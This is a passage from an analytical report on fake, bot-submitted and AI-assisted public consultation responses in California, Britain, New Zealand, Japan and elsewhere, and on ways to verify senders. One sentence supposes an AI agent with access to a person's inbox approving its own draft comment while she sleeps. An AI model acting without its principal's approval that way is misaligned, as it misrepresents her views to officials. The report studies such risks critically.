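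If those three people are right, the district received at least three falsely attributed comments, which alone would justify asking CiviClick for its records. But five replies are weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing would run from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised emails.

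The five were not a random sample, either, because 97% of the people whom the district contacted did not answer. People who learned that a stranger had used their name probably had more reason to reply than people who had sent the email. If those who had not consented were 3.5 times as likely to answer, three denials and two confirmations would be the expected result with only 30% of the emails unauthorised. If they were 13.5 times as likely, the figure would be 10%. The bias could also run the other way, since people who had never dealt with the district might take its message for spam, and invented people can't reply. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the share of unauthorised emails among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

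A denial can also be an honest mistake, because an email that took ten seconds to send is easy to forget. Williams suggested that some of the constituents in North Carolina who denied writing might have forgotten doing so.

Other attempts to check the South Coast emails have found more possible fakes without improving the estimate. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not written, QOSHE reports. It would be wrong to add them to the district's results and conclude that seven of nine emails were fake, because the Sierra Club had supported the rules and nobody has said how the campaigner chose whom to call or how many did not answer. Advocates also put a search tool online so that people could look for their own names, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*. The tool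 is useful for finding victims, but its users will mostly be people who already suspect something. Nichols, in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, correctly writes that a majority of the people who answered the district denied sending the comments, but that majority was three of five people.

A sound audit would start by converting the list of emails into a list of people and sampling it at random. If 5% of the senders had not consented, a random sample of 60 people would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. To measure the share to within about five percentage points, the district would need around 400 answers, and it would have to pursue those 400 people by letter, by phone and perhaps in person. At the response rate it got, the district could also collect 400 answers by contacting nearly 14,000 people, but those answers would be as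 unrepresentative as the first five.

The district should also find contact details independently, because the email address on a comment may belong to whoever filed it. It could use the electoral roll, since Klink says the senders were voters. Interviewers should show people the text and ask separately whether they sent it or let someone else send it, whether they had seen the wording, and whether they agree with it. They should accept "I don't remember" as an answer.

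Two more steps would make the answers easier to interpret. The district could ask the same questions of people who wrote in favour of the rules, since thousands of supportive comments arrived too. If one in twenty of them also denied writing, forgetfulness would probably explain a similar rate of denial among opponents. The district could also ask CiviClick for its consent records on everyone in the sample and compare them with what people said. The records alone would not prove consent, because the marketing firms in the 2017 net neutrality case invented consents.

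In March 2026 Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments. By June the agency was also considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Such verification, like a reCAPTCHA, might stop bots but not a person using someone else's name.

### Did the emails change the vote?

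Klink said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said that they "won by one vote". Both were promoting their services, and one changed vote would only have produced a tie. The Times had better evidence from agency insiders, who said that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. However, the paper's story quotes none of the seven members who voted against the rules, and the district's spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had influenced them.

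The board members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. According to GovTech's reprint, a federal court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and the US Attorney in the region had threatened the board with a legal challenge. SoCalGas and its allies had also encouraged mayors and other officials to object. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Several board members hold local office, so objections from local politicians may well have influenced them more than emails from strangers. Many of the people who spoke against the rules at the meeting cited the cost to households, and nobody has suggested that those speakers were fake.

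No one can say which of these pressures mattered without testimony from the members or records of what they read. Some commentators have been too confident, including Weinberg (2026), who writes in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* that the "manufactured volume of machine-generated input" drove the outcome. In North Carolina, a similar flood of emails may have hurt the sponsor. The Forsyth County commissioners voted unanimously to raise concerns about the pipeline, and one said the sloppy campaign had made him wonder about the company's maintenance.

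### Calls for an investigation, and a new state law

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reports that 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request to Bonta and four district attorneys a month later, which also covered the Bay Area emails. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none of the prosecutors appears to have announced one since.

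State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the day after the Times published its story. An analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes the story at length as evidence that the problem was real. In the same document, Cabaldon describes the South Coast comments as "AI-generated", although the Times had not established that they were. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, and the governor signed it on 30 September.

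The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on rulemaking, open meetings and public records. It does not stop people from using AI to take part themselves, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. Ana could therefore send her dictated page, and probably her six generic paragraphs too. The bill might not allow an agent to comment for her on fifty proposals a week.

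The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to make it look as if a real person had contacted an agency. This is close to what the South Coast emails are alleged to have done, but the ban applies only if the offender used AI. If, as Clevinger says, no AI was used, the ban would not have covered the emails even if all of them had been unauthorised. This section of the law sets no penalty of its own, and the law should take effect only in January 2027. Any case over the 2025 emails would have to rely on older laws, and Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, has suggested those on fraud and identity theft.

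Oakland Privacy, the only organisation the committee listed as opposed, worried that officials would answer unwelcome comments with "you're not human, you're an AI". The final text offers some protection by letting people use AI for their own comments. But it also lets agencies use tools that detect AI, and it isn't obvious what an official should do with a positive result. Ana's dictated page might well trigger such a tool. Weinberg, who supported the bill, conceded that it didn't solve the problem of verifying comments at scale.

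### How the same emails could have been legitimate

The 20,000 emails could have been legitimate, even with the same wording, sponsor and platform, if each listed sender had received an accurate description of the rules, had a chance to read the email CiviClick was going to send, and approved it. Each sender would also have had to approve a new version after the district amended the rules. CiviClick could have asked for confirmation by text message and kept the replies, and the district could have checked 60 senders before the vote. Under those conditions, it would not have mattered whether the text came from a person, a template or a language model, as long as any personal details were true.

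The district would still have had to interpret the total. It should have counted people instead of emails, so that anyone who wrote in both rounds counted once, and it should have known who paid for the campaign. The board would then have learned that perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 of the more than half a million residents approached by a paid campaign objected to the rules when someone made it easy to say so. That would have been a good reason to look again at what the rules would cost households, but it would not have shown what most of the district's 17 million residents wanted.

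## Telling bots from people: a British vaping consultation and a New Zealand bill

Officials judging whether a person is behind a response can mistakenly count a bot's output as public opinion or dismiss real people as bots. Britain's health department avoided the first mistake in 2023, as far as anyone can tell, but a New Zealand minister made the second in 2025.

### The British responses

In October 2023 the UK government consulted on a plan to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, and on ways to reduce vaping by children, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care's form, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), asked tick-box questions and let people explain each answer in up to 300 words. The department received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. It concluded that automated programs had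 submitted 90,835 of them, and it analysed the other 27,921. Its outcome report, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), gives these figures, but the opening summary mentions only "nearly 28,000 responses".

In October 2026 Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short study of the flagged responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes the study in detail. All but two of the 90,835 flagged responses answered exactly three questions. The form had 71, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a paper on the industry's arguments. More than 99.9% of the responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and just as many gave social media as the source of news about the consultation.

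Among the responses that the department kept, 79.6% supported restrictions, which is about 22,200 people if everyone answered that question. If the department had counted all 118,756 responses, these supporters would have made up only 18.7%, and the large majority in favour would have been reversed. Maani and Gilmore say 81.3% would have appeared to disagree, but that figure seems to count everyone who did not support restrictions as an opponent, including anyone who ticked "don't know". The result would have reversed anyway, because the flagged responses alone were 76% of the total.

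The department said it identified the fraudulent responses because their data did not fit the path people take through the form when they fill it in by hand. Many were duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Maani and Gilmore could not check any of this. The department refused their first request for data because of the cost, and a narrower one because it considered the metadata and demographic details exempt from disclosure. It eventually released only the answers.

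Supporters would have lost their majority only if more than 16,500 of the flagged responses, or about 18%, had come from genuine opponents. That seems unlikely, but genuine responses could leave the same traces if a campaign website showed its supporters one question and sent their answers to the department from its own server. The responses would then be identical, skip most of the form and arrive quickly from a few addresses, even though a person had chosen each answer. There is no evidence that this happened. Still, the department says it "unambiguously" identified automated programs, and its evidence better supports the claim that software submitted the responses than the claim that nobody had approved them.

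None of the flagged responses contained any free text, so a language model had nothing to write, and a short script that ticked the same three boxes would have been enough. Someone could have used AI to write the script, but the study doesn't establish what technology the senders used. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers only to automated responses, but newspapers and websites called the programs AI bots. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, said that artificial intelligence had created the responses, and The Guardian described the episode as an attempt to use AI to derail health policy.

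The label matters because the case is weak evidence of how well officials can spot AI-written responses. These programs were crude. A program that wrote a few plausible sentences in some of the text boxes and submitted responses from thousands of different addresses would have been much harder to find. The department told The Guardian that its controls had worked, but it can only know that they worked on the programs it caught.

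Nobody knows who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the number and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence consultations. When the UK consulted on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because people may willingly send campaign responses.

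The department also set aside some responses that were presumably sincere. It required respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. It summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy, because a World Health Organization treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from the industry's interests. People may disagree with that rule, but the department applied it openly and did not claim the responses were fake.

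### The New Zealand submissions

New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Bill was a proposal to set principles for good regulation and create a board to assess laws against them. David Seymour, leader of the ACT party and Minister for Regulation, sponsored it. The Ministry for Regulation consulted on the bill over the southern summer of 2024–25 and received 22,821 submissions. According to its *Summary of Submissions* (2025), 20,108 opposed the bill, 76 supported it at least partly, and 2,637 took no clear position.

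In June 2025 Seymour, by then also deputy prime minister, dismissed these figures in an interview reported in RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025). He said that 99.5% of the submissions existed because "somebody figured out how to make a bot make fake submissions", as quoted in Aaron W's request for his evidence, *All information supporting your claim regarding Regulatory Standards Bill Submissions*. Seymour turned out to have no evidence. The Ministry for Regulation replied to a similar request, in *Official information request* (2025), that it held no analysis supporting the claim, no definition of a bot, and no correspondence with Seymour's office about the matter.

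The ministry's count is inconsistent with his claim. If 99.5% of the submissions had been fake, only about 114 would have been genuine, but 481 came from organisations and from iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and the kinship groups within them). The organisations included nine local government bodies and two law firms.

The ministry had found that a large number of submissions relied wholly or largely on shared templates, and it had told Seymour so in a briefing on its initial findings. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025) shows that the ministry sent him the final summary in March. One template was a paragraph attributed to an emeritus professor, and another came from the opposition Labour Party. A third was a list of 100 sentences, all objecting to the bill on the basis of the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown. Someone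 who picked three sentences from that list would have sent a text they had not written but that few others had sent.

McGregor's *Do David Seymour’s ‘Victim of the Day’ social media posts* explains that most submissions came through online tools from groups such as ActionStation, which let people send a prepared statement or edit it lightly. People usually still send the submissions themselves, according to RNZ's *The David Seymour ‘bots’ debate* (2025). Tania Waikato, a lawyer for Toitū te Tiriti, which campaigned against the bill, said people had given up part of their summer holidays to take part. In Te Ao Māori News' *Tania Waikato calls Seymours ‘bots’ claim to be a ‘huge insult’* (2025), she described a hard push for submissions in the last five days.

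Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that has built such tools, distrusts the ones that don't let people change the text, because they work more like petitions. But he thinks officials shouldn't treat similar submissions as identical. David Wilson, the Clerk of the House of Representatives, told RNZ that template submissions were legitimate and had been around for many years, first as photocopied forms.

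In *Dr David Wilson* (2025), a broadcast interview, Wilson was also confident that there had been no reports of bots making submissions to Parliament. But the ministry, not Parliament, ran this consultation, so his assurance doesn't settle whether bots responded to it. The ministry's staff read every email, but its reply describes no check on who sent them, even though the requester had asked about authenticity. Some of the 20,108 opponents may therefore not have existed, but there is no evidence of this, and the repeated wording has obvious human explanations.

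Seymour later said he had meant not literal bots but online campaigns, which produce "non-representative samples" of public opinion. The objection is reasonable, and the ministry itself had said it did not assess whether the submitters represented the population. But the objection applies equally to the people who wrote their own submissions and to the 76 supporters. It also concerns what the number of submissions shows, whereas he had originally claimed that nobody had made them.

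The British government was less cautious when the results supported its policy. Its announcement, *Disposable vapes banned to protect children’s health*, cited the support of nearly 70% of "parents, teachers, healthcare professionals and the general public" for a ban on disposable vapes. Those people had chosen to respond and were not typical of the country. Only 2.4% of individual respondents were 75 or older, compared with 8.7% of the population.

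In both countries, ministers were rejecting responses that opposed their own proposals. That is a good reason for someone outside the department to check the British decision, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. An independent auditor could examine the IP addresses in confidence.

### What readers can tell from the text

The British department had no text to read. When a response does contain text, early experiments suggested that officials would do badly if they tried to judge from the prose whether a person sent it.

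Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, ran the first well-known test on a government website and described it in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He trained GPT-2, an early language model, on earlier comments about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He then used a program to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, more than half of all the comments received. People he asked to sort human comments from machine-written ones did no better than chance. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

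For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how officials respond to machine-written emails, not whether they can identify them. They sent more than 30,000 emails on six issues to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to answer the machine-written ones. Most emails got no answer, and a reply doesn't prove that the legislator believed the email or was influenced by it. But the legislators' offices evidently did not screen out GPT-3's emails.

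The researchers invented the senders in both experiments, so a reader who recognised the machine's writing and rejected it would have been right. Outside an experiment, a real constituent who had asked a model for help could send the same prose, and rejecting it would be a mistake.

Researchers could once identify bots in surveys by their nonsensical or repeated answers. *Attack of the bots* describes a compromised health survey from 2022–23 in which 24 supposed participants gave the same answer to a personal question about how dating apps made them feel. These signs have become less reliable. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* reports that bots' written answers to a survey about a long hangar fire in California made sense, so the researchers had to rely on other evidence.

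Detection of AI text has improved too. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. By 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues had found that people who often use language models for writing can be very good at recognising their output. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Weiss's finding that people can't tell is therefore out of date, at least for experienced readers judging whole articles. The newer result may not apply to consultation comments, which can be only a few sentences long and partly rewritten by a person.

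Even a good detector makes a noticeable number of mistakes in a large consultation. If people had written all 22,821 submissions on the New Zealand bill and a detector had wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 228 people would have been accused of submitting machine-written text. Even a detector that never made a mistake would only show whether a person or a machine wrote the wording.

Telling bots from people may settle little, as a dispute over the European Commission's recent consultation on tobacco rules shows. The Dutch news outlets Pointer and NOS reported that about 30% of the responses were AI-generated, according to Torbidoni's *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (2026). That would be roughly 27,000 of the nearly 90,000 responses. The text came from a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris had provided. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the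 European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, says the company concealed its identity when it provided the tool.

*Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that the company told DutchNews.nl it had used standard AI settings to make people's texts readable and had not steered them. Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped people argue against regulation but offered nothing to those in favour. Even if the investigators are right about all 27,000 texts, the Commission would still need to know whether people used the tool willingly, what they typed into it, and whether they knew who had built it, none of which a detector can show.

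### What checks on the sender can tell

All the alternatives to reading the text involve checking who sent a comment or how it was sent. These checks differ in what they prove and in what honest people must do to pass them.

| Check | What it can show | Whom it may shut out | Cost in anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Software probably submitted a batch of responses | People on shared networks or using a campaign's website | The agency records connections and timings |
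| Reading the text | At best, whether AI produced the wording | People who use AI for help, or whose prose resembles a model's | None beyond what the text reveals |
| Confirmation message | Someone with access to an account approved the response | People without email or a phone, or who miss the message | The agency holds a contact address |
| Official identity | Someone used a particular person's identity | People without documents, or afraid to give their names | The agency or its contractor learns who they are |
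| Personhood credential | Someone used a credential issued to a real, distinct person | People who can't or won't enrol | The agency need not learn the name, but the issuer may |

Checks of technical traces are good at catching crude automation, and most respondents never notice them, but enthusiastic people can leave similar traces. The dating-app survey received 13 responses in about six months, then more than 500 in a single hour after the link appeared on social media. Most of the later responses were probably from bots. Waikato's five-day push would also have produced a sudden surge, but from people. The Critic, a British magazine, made a similar point about claims that bots had sent 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on vaping taxes. It noted that an EU consultation on daylight saving time had attracted 4.6 million responses in 2018 without any conspiracy.

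Bots also behave differently from one another. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* found that suspected bots left only 5% of questions blank, compared with 13% for probable humans. The bots in the British consultation left almost the whole form blank, so a filter for suspiciously complete answers would have let all 90,833 of their responses through.

With a confirmation message, the agency emails or texts the response back to the sender and counts it only if the recipient approves it. This would have exposed much of the 2017 net neutrality fraud, provided the agency had reached the people named and not an address controlled by the firm. The message has to contain the full text to be evidence of approval, because a link that says "confirm your email address" shows only that the account works.

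Confirming comments by email does little to show that the respondents are distinct, because one person can open many accounts. An AI agent with access to Ana's inbox could also approve its own draft of her comment on the drawbridge while she was asleep. And many honest people would ignore the message, as most of the listed senders did in Southern California. Agencies could lose fewer honest comments by contacting only a random sample, but they would then learn about the batch as a whole and not about each response.

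An official identity check makes it much harder to invent people or respond twice. It would also deter some of the people a consultation most needs to hear from. A worker in a vape shop may have useful things to say about sales to children but be unwilling to say them under her own name. The British consultation received 248 responses from people aged 13 to 17, whom the vaping proposals were supposed to protect, and many of them may have had no suitable identity document. The agency can limit the harm by not publishing names, as New Zealand's ministry did, but respondents still have to trust the agency.

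A personhood credential tries to avoid that trade-off. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, which need not reveal who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out two requirements in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer gives each person only one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites can trace what the person does with it from one site to another. A consultation could then accept one response per credential without collecting names. (It would not automatically know where people live, which matters more when residents vote on a city's budget.)

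The issuer still has to establish that each applicant is a distinct person, perhaps from official documents or a biometric scan, so some people will struggle to enrol or will refuse. If there are several issuers, someone may get a credential from each. Holders can also lend their credentials or sell the use of them. The industry campaign in 2017 paid about 50 cents a comment, and many people might sell the use of their credentials for that much. Requiring credentials would still have made the fraud more expensive, since the student who invented 7.7 million people would have needed one for each.

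Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. That is roughly true of checks everyone must pass before responding, but less true of checking a random sample afterwards. It is also less true of inspecting server logs, as long as officials use the logs to decide whom to contact and don't automatically delete responses.

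An official identity or a personhood credential can help establish that a commenter exists, which is one part of sincerity. An agency can use a confirmation message to check whether she approved the text, and could also ask whether it states her view, though she might click yes without reading. Technical traces are only indirect evidence about sincerity, because they show officials which comments to check for a real person behind them. AI-text detection addresses only authorship. It would probably flag Ana's dictated page and pass the handwritten letter that her neighbour filed in her name. If the agency sent both texts to Ana and asked whether they were hers, she could tell it which one to keep.

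## Ordinary people who write to government with AI

Many honest people now use AI to write to public bodies, though fraud gets most of the attention. They often want something and find the paperwork hard. To appeal against a council tax band in England, a householder has to look up similar houses and write to the Valuation Office Agency. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could do all of this for "one click and about 12p", roughly a third of what the broadband industry paid for each fake comment in 2017.

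Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini model concern dealings with government. Freedman (2026) puts that at around 2 billion requests a year in *Drowning in slop*, an essay on how the British state is coping with AI. Many presumably come from people who want a rule explained and never send the government anything.

### Eighty-four surges in demand

Schmitz and colleagues use the term *agentic flooding* when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service and the surge substantially strains the service. In August 2026 they published 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions.

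The search covered 12 countries and the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to public participation. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then researched the candidates and reviewed the results, and a human checked each case before it went into the collection. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement from the government body or another reputable source attributing the change to AI. Fewer than one candidate in twenty met all three requirements, and the last excluded the most.

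In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. They still did the rest by hand, and the researchers found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and campaigns that filed bulk challenges to American voter rolls.

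This is mostly reassuring about approval, because someone who pastes a letter into a government form herself knows that she has sent it, whether or not she has read it carefully. But the 87% may partly reflect what officials can notice. They can often tell that a machine wrote a letter, but a form with ticks and dates looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

The collection can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time, and some surges began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues say their method supports no causal or statistical claims, so these are only potential cases of flooding. They argue that anyone who doubts AI's role would have to believe that many different sources had independently made the same mistake. But those mistakes might not be independent, because officials in different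 countries read similar news stories and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. David Seymour's baseless remark about bots in New Zealand, which was not one of the 12 countries, shows how little an official may know when he explains a surge. Freedman, who reproduces the researchers' chart of 12 surges, goes further than their evidence allows when he says that language models are "clearly playing an important role".

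### Planning letters and nuclear power

About a quarter of the cases concern consultations, requests for official information and similar channels. Schmitz and colleagues give ten cases as examples, three of which are consultations, in England, Germany and Japan. In all three, they recorded submissions becoming more numerous and more complex.

In England, councils use local plans to decide where homes and businesses can be built. A council consults early on, under Regulation 18, and again on a finished draft, under Regulation 19. At the second stage it asks whether the plan complies with the law and is "sound", a technical test that most residents would struggle to address without help. A resident who thinks a proposed estate will flood can now ask a model to explain the test and put her point in those terms. Individual planning applications attract AI-drafted letters too, and Local Government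 Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* mentions planning objections alongside consultation responses.

The German example is public comments on environmental impact assessments, which set out the likely effects of projects such as major roads.

More is known about the Japanese example, a consultation on the country's energy strategy. The government's new plan dropped a commitment to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, says in *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) that many of the comments called for a nuclear phase-out. CNIC was responding to reports that the government was worried about public comments in general, because so many were identical, anonymous, written by AI or just the word "No".

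CNIC argued that an AI-written comment "certainly represents the person's opinion", because the AI follows the writer's instructions. That is usually a fair presumption, but "certainly" is too strong. In 2023 a patent attorney in Yokohama, Kenji Suzuki, sent the Japanese government a comment on intellectual property and said that ChatGPT had written part of it. According to Asia News Network's *AI-generated text undermining societal norms in Japan* (2023), he wrote a plain sentence and told the model to rephrase it in the style of a young and mischievous chief executive. It came back with "The idea of designing management [systems] is pretty cool", which Suzuki says he would never have thought of himself. He chose to send it, so he approved the text. But the model was following his instructions when it gave him a new idea, and only he could say whether he believed it. (Models also leave things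 out, which is harder for the sender to notice.)

CNIC gives a more convincing explanation of why the comments pile up, which is that volumes rise when the government is pushing a controversial policy, such as nuclear power or the reuse of contaminated soil. The soil consultation drew 207,000 comments, and 96% had matching wording, according to a Nikkei headline that CNIC cites. People copying a template would produce that pattern, but people who each asked a model for a new letter probably would not.

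CNIC also argues that the public competes on numbers because the government asks for comments only at the last stage, when it has little room to change its mind. The UK Supreme Court's first test of a fair consultation addresses the same problem by requiring that proposals still be at a formative stage. If CNIC is right, an authority could reduce the volume of comments by consulting sooner, without having to find out who had used AI.

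### How authorities responded, and who bears the cost

Governments explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases. In 21 cases they brought in their own AI tools. For the English local plans, for example, software analysed the sentiment of large numbers of comments. In 14 cases they made it harder or more expensive to submit. The German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese also blocked some submissions by IP address.

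A batch dismissal can be fair. If 5,000 people make the same objection to a road, the authority can consider it once and send all of them the same explanation of why it disagrees. It is unfair if the authority batches letters because they look machine-written and never considers what they say. A model might give a hundred residents the same opening paragraph, but one of their letters might also mention a well that isn't on the developer's map. Schmitz and colleagues say that batch dismissals appear effective, but they mean effective at relieving overworked staff, and they didn't measure the results. A batch dismissal could relieve staff even if the authority overlooked the well.

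Blocking IP addresses is even cruder. It doesn't stop a campaign that has many addresses, but it catches people on shared networks and could stop someone who has good reason to submit twice. Japan's comment form has a limit of 6,000 characters, while proposals can run to hundreds of pages, so CNIC says that one submission is sometimes not enough.

Other kinds of friction also exclude people. Poorer people are the most likely to give up when there is a fee, and people who work shifts may be unable to attend an appointment in person. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to use such measures anyway, because they can introduce them quickly during a surge, whereas redesigning a service can take years. Freedman, writing about Britain, says that modern states ration demand by making their processes difficult to use, often deliberately. He worries that a panicked attempt to restore that difficulty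 would hurt the people who most need help. It would also change the answers a consultation receives, because the opinions of people who gave up would be missing.

Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to check in advance which services are exposed, establish which responses are legal, and build digital identity into the most vulnerable services. Digital identity would let an authority limit how many submissions each person can make, which is sensible for tax appeals. But CNIC gives the example of a consultation where digital identity could silence government employees who oppose official policy.

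Some officials do not restrict AI use and hold the sender responsible. The Japanese ministry that oversees public comments said in 2023 that sending AI-written comments was not illegal, and that each agency could decide whether to reflect such opinions in its policies. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, describes a similar position in Australia, where parliamentary inquiries have received AI-generated submissions. The president of the Senate, Sue Lines, said that committees test the information they receive but that submitters are responsible for its accuracy. This approach places almost no burden on honest people, but it works only if the committee knows who the submitters are and tests their information.

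People who write to individual politicians may not lose much by using AI either. American state legislators were almost as likely to answer Kreps and Kriner's machine-written emails as those written by students. This is reassuring for real constituents who write badly and need help.

### Complaints about banks and lenders

Consultations rarely provide good data on how many people use AI. The best measurements come from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards them to banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies and publishes the text of many.

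Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints from January 2022 onwards. They estimated the AI share of the whole collection from its vocabulary without classifying individual complaints, which avoids accusing anyone of using AI. Suppose people use the word "pivotal" in 1 sentence per thousand and models use it in 11. If it appears in 3 sentences per thousand in the collection, the share written by models is (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 20%. The real calculation applies the same principle to many words.

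The estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which must be error. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and then levelled off, reaching 17.7% a year later. Liang and colleagues suggest that either most of the people inclined to use AI had already started, or newer models' writing had become harder to distinguish from people's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which presents the same estimates, acknowledges that the method can't reliably detect AI text that a person has edited heavily. So it would probably miss some of the most careful users. The data end in 2024, and the share could be much higher now.

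AI use was more common in highly urban areas, at 18.2%, than elsewhere, at 10.9%. It was also more common in areas where fewer people have degrees, at 19.9%, than in better-educated areas, at 17.4%, and this gap was a little wider among highly urban areas alone. The education result is more surprising, because new technology usually spreads first among the well educated. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may act as an equaliser for people with a grievance. That is possible, but the gap is only 2.5 points, and it compares neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so the AI users in a less educated area could easily be its graduates.

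AI may also be encouraging more people to complain. Chen writes that complaints to the CFPB had risen fivefold by September 2026 and that AI-assisted filings drove the increase. He attributes this to Schmitz's research, but Schmitz and colleagues say that their data can't support causal claims. Chen also gives neither a starting date nor a count, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if complaints did rise fivefold, AI drafting may explain only part of the increase. If complaints rose from 100 to 500 and AI helped write 18% of the 500, that would be 90 complaints, less than a quarter of the extra 400. Unless the AI share has grown a great deal since 2024, something else must have caused most of the rise. Perhaps firms are filing disputes for paying customers, or people are learning from AI models that they can complain and then writing the letters themselves.

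*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) presents observational and experimental evidence that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT for complaints and that the language of these complaints is measurably different. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints to the CFPB and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win relief, meaning money or some other remedy from the company. That correlation alone is weak evidence that the AI made the difference, because people who use AI may also keep better records, and a detector may flag well-organised prose that a person wrote. Shin and Kim therefore also ran experiments, which supported the idea that a model's edits make a complaint more persuasive. In German social courts, by contrast, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI helps claimants win.

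If AI does help people to win relief, that is good when they deserved it and had been explaining themselves badly. It is bad when the company grants relief because the complaint is well written rather than justified. A complaint at least rests on a fact that somebody can check. If a customer says the bank charged a fee twice, the bank's records will show whether it did, no matter who wrote the letter or how many other customers have complained. Ana's comment also contains some checkable facts, such as when nurses cross, but no record would show whether she is right to want the drawbridge closed at 6:30. The agency has only her word that she wants this, which is one reason people look for effort as reassurance that a comment is sincere.

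A complainant also keeps whatever she wins, while a consultation response has only a tiny chance of influencing a decision that affects everybody. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect the worst flooding in services where people can win money and where complicated applications have held demand down. Consultations may be less exposed, because many people won't write about a local plan even if it takes only a minute.

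### Does effort show that people mean it?

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 40% oppose a plan and the rest support it. The council invites comments. The made-up numbers below illustrate what can happen when writing comments gets easier.

| Time needed to write | Supporters who write | Opponents who write | Opposed, as a share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour for everyone | 120 | 800 | 87% |
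| A minute for everyone | 3,000 | 2,400 | 44% |
| A minute for opponents, an hour for supporters | 120 | 2,400 | 95% |

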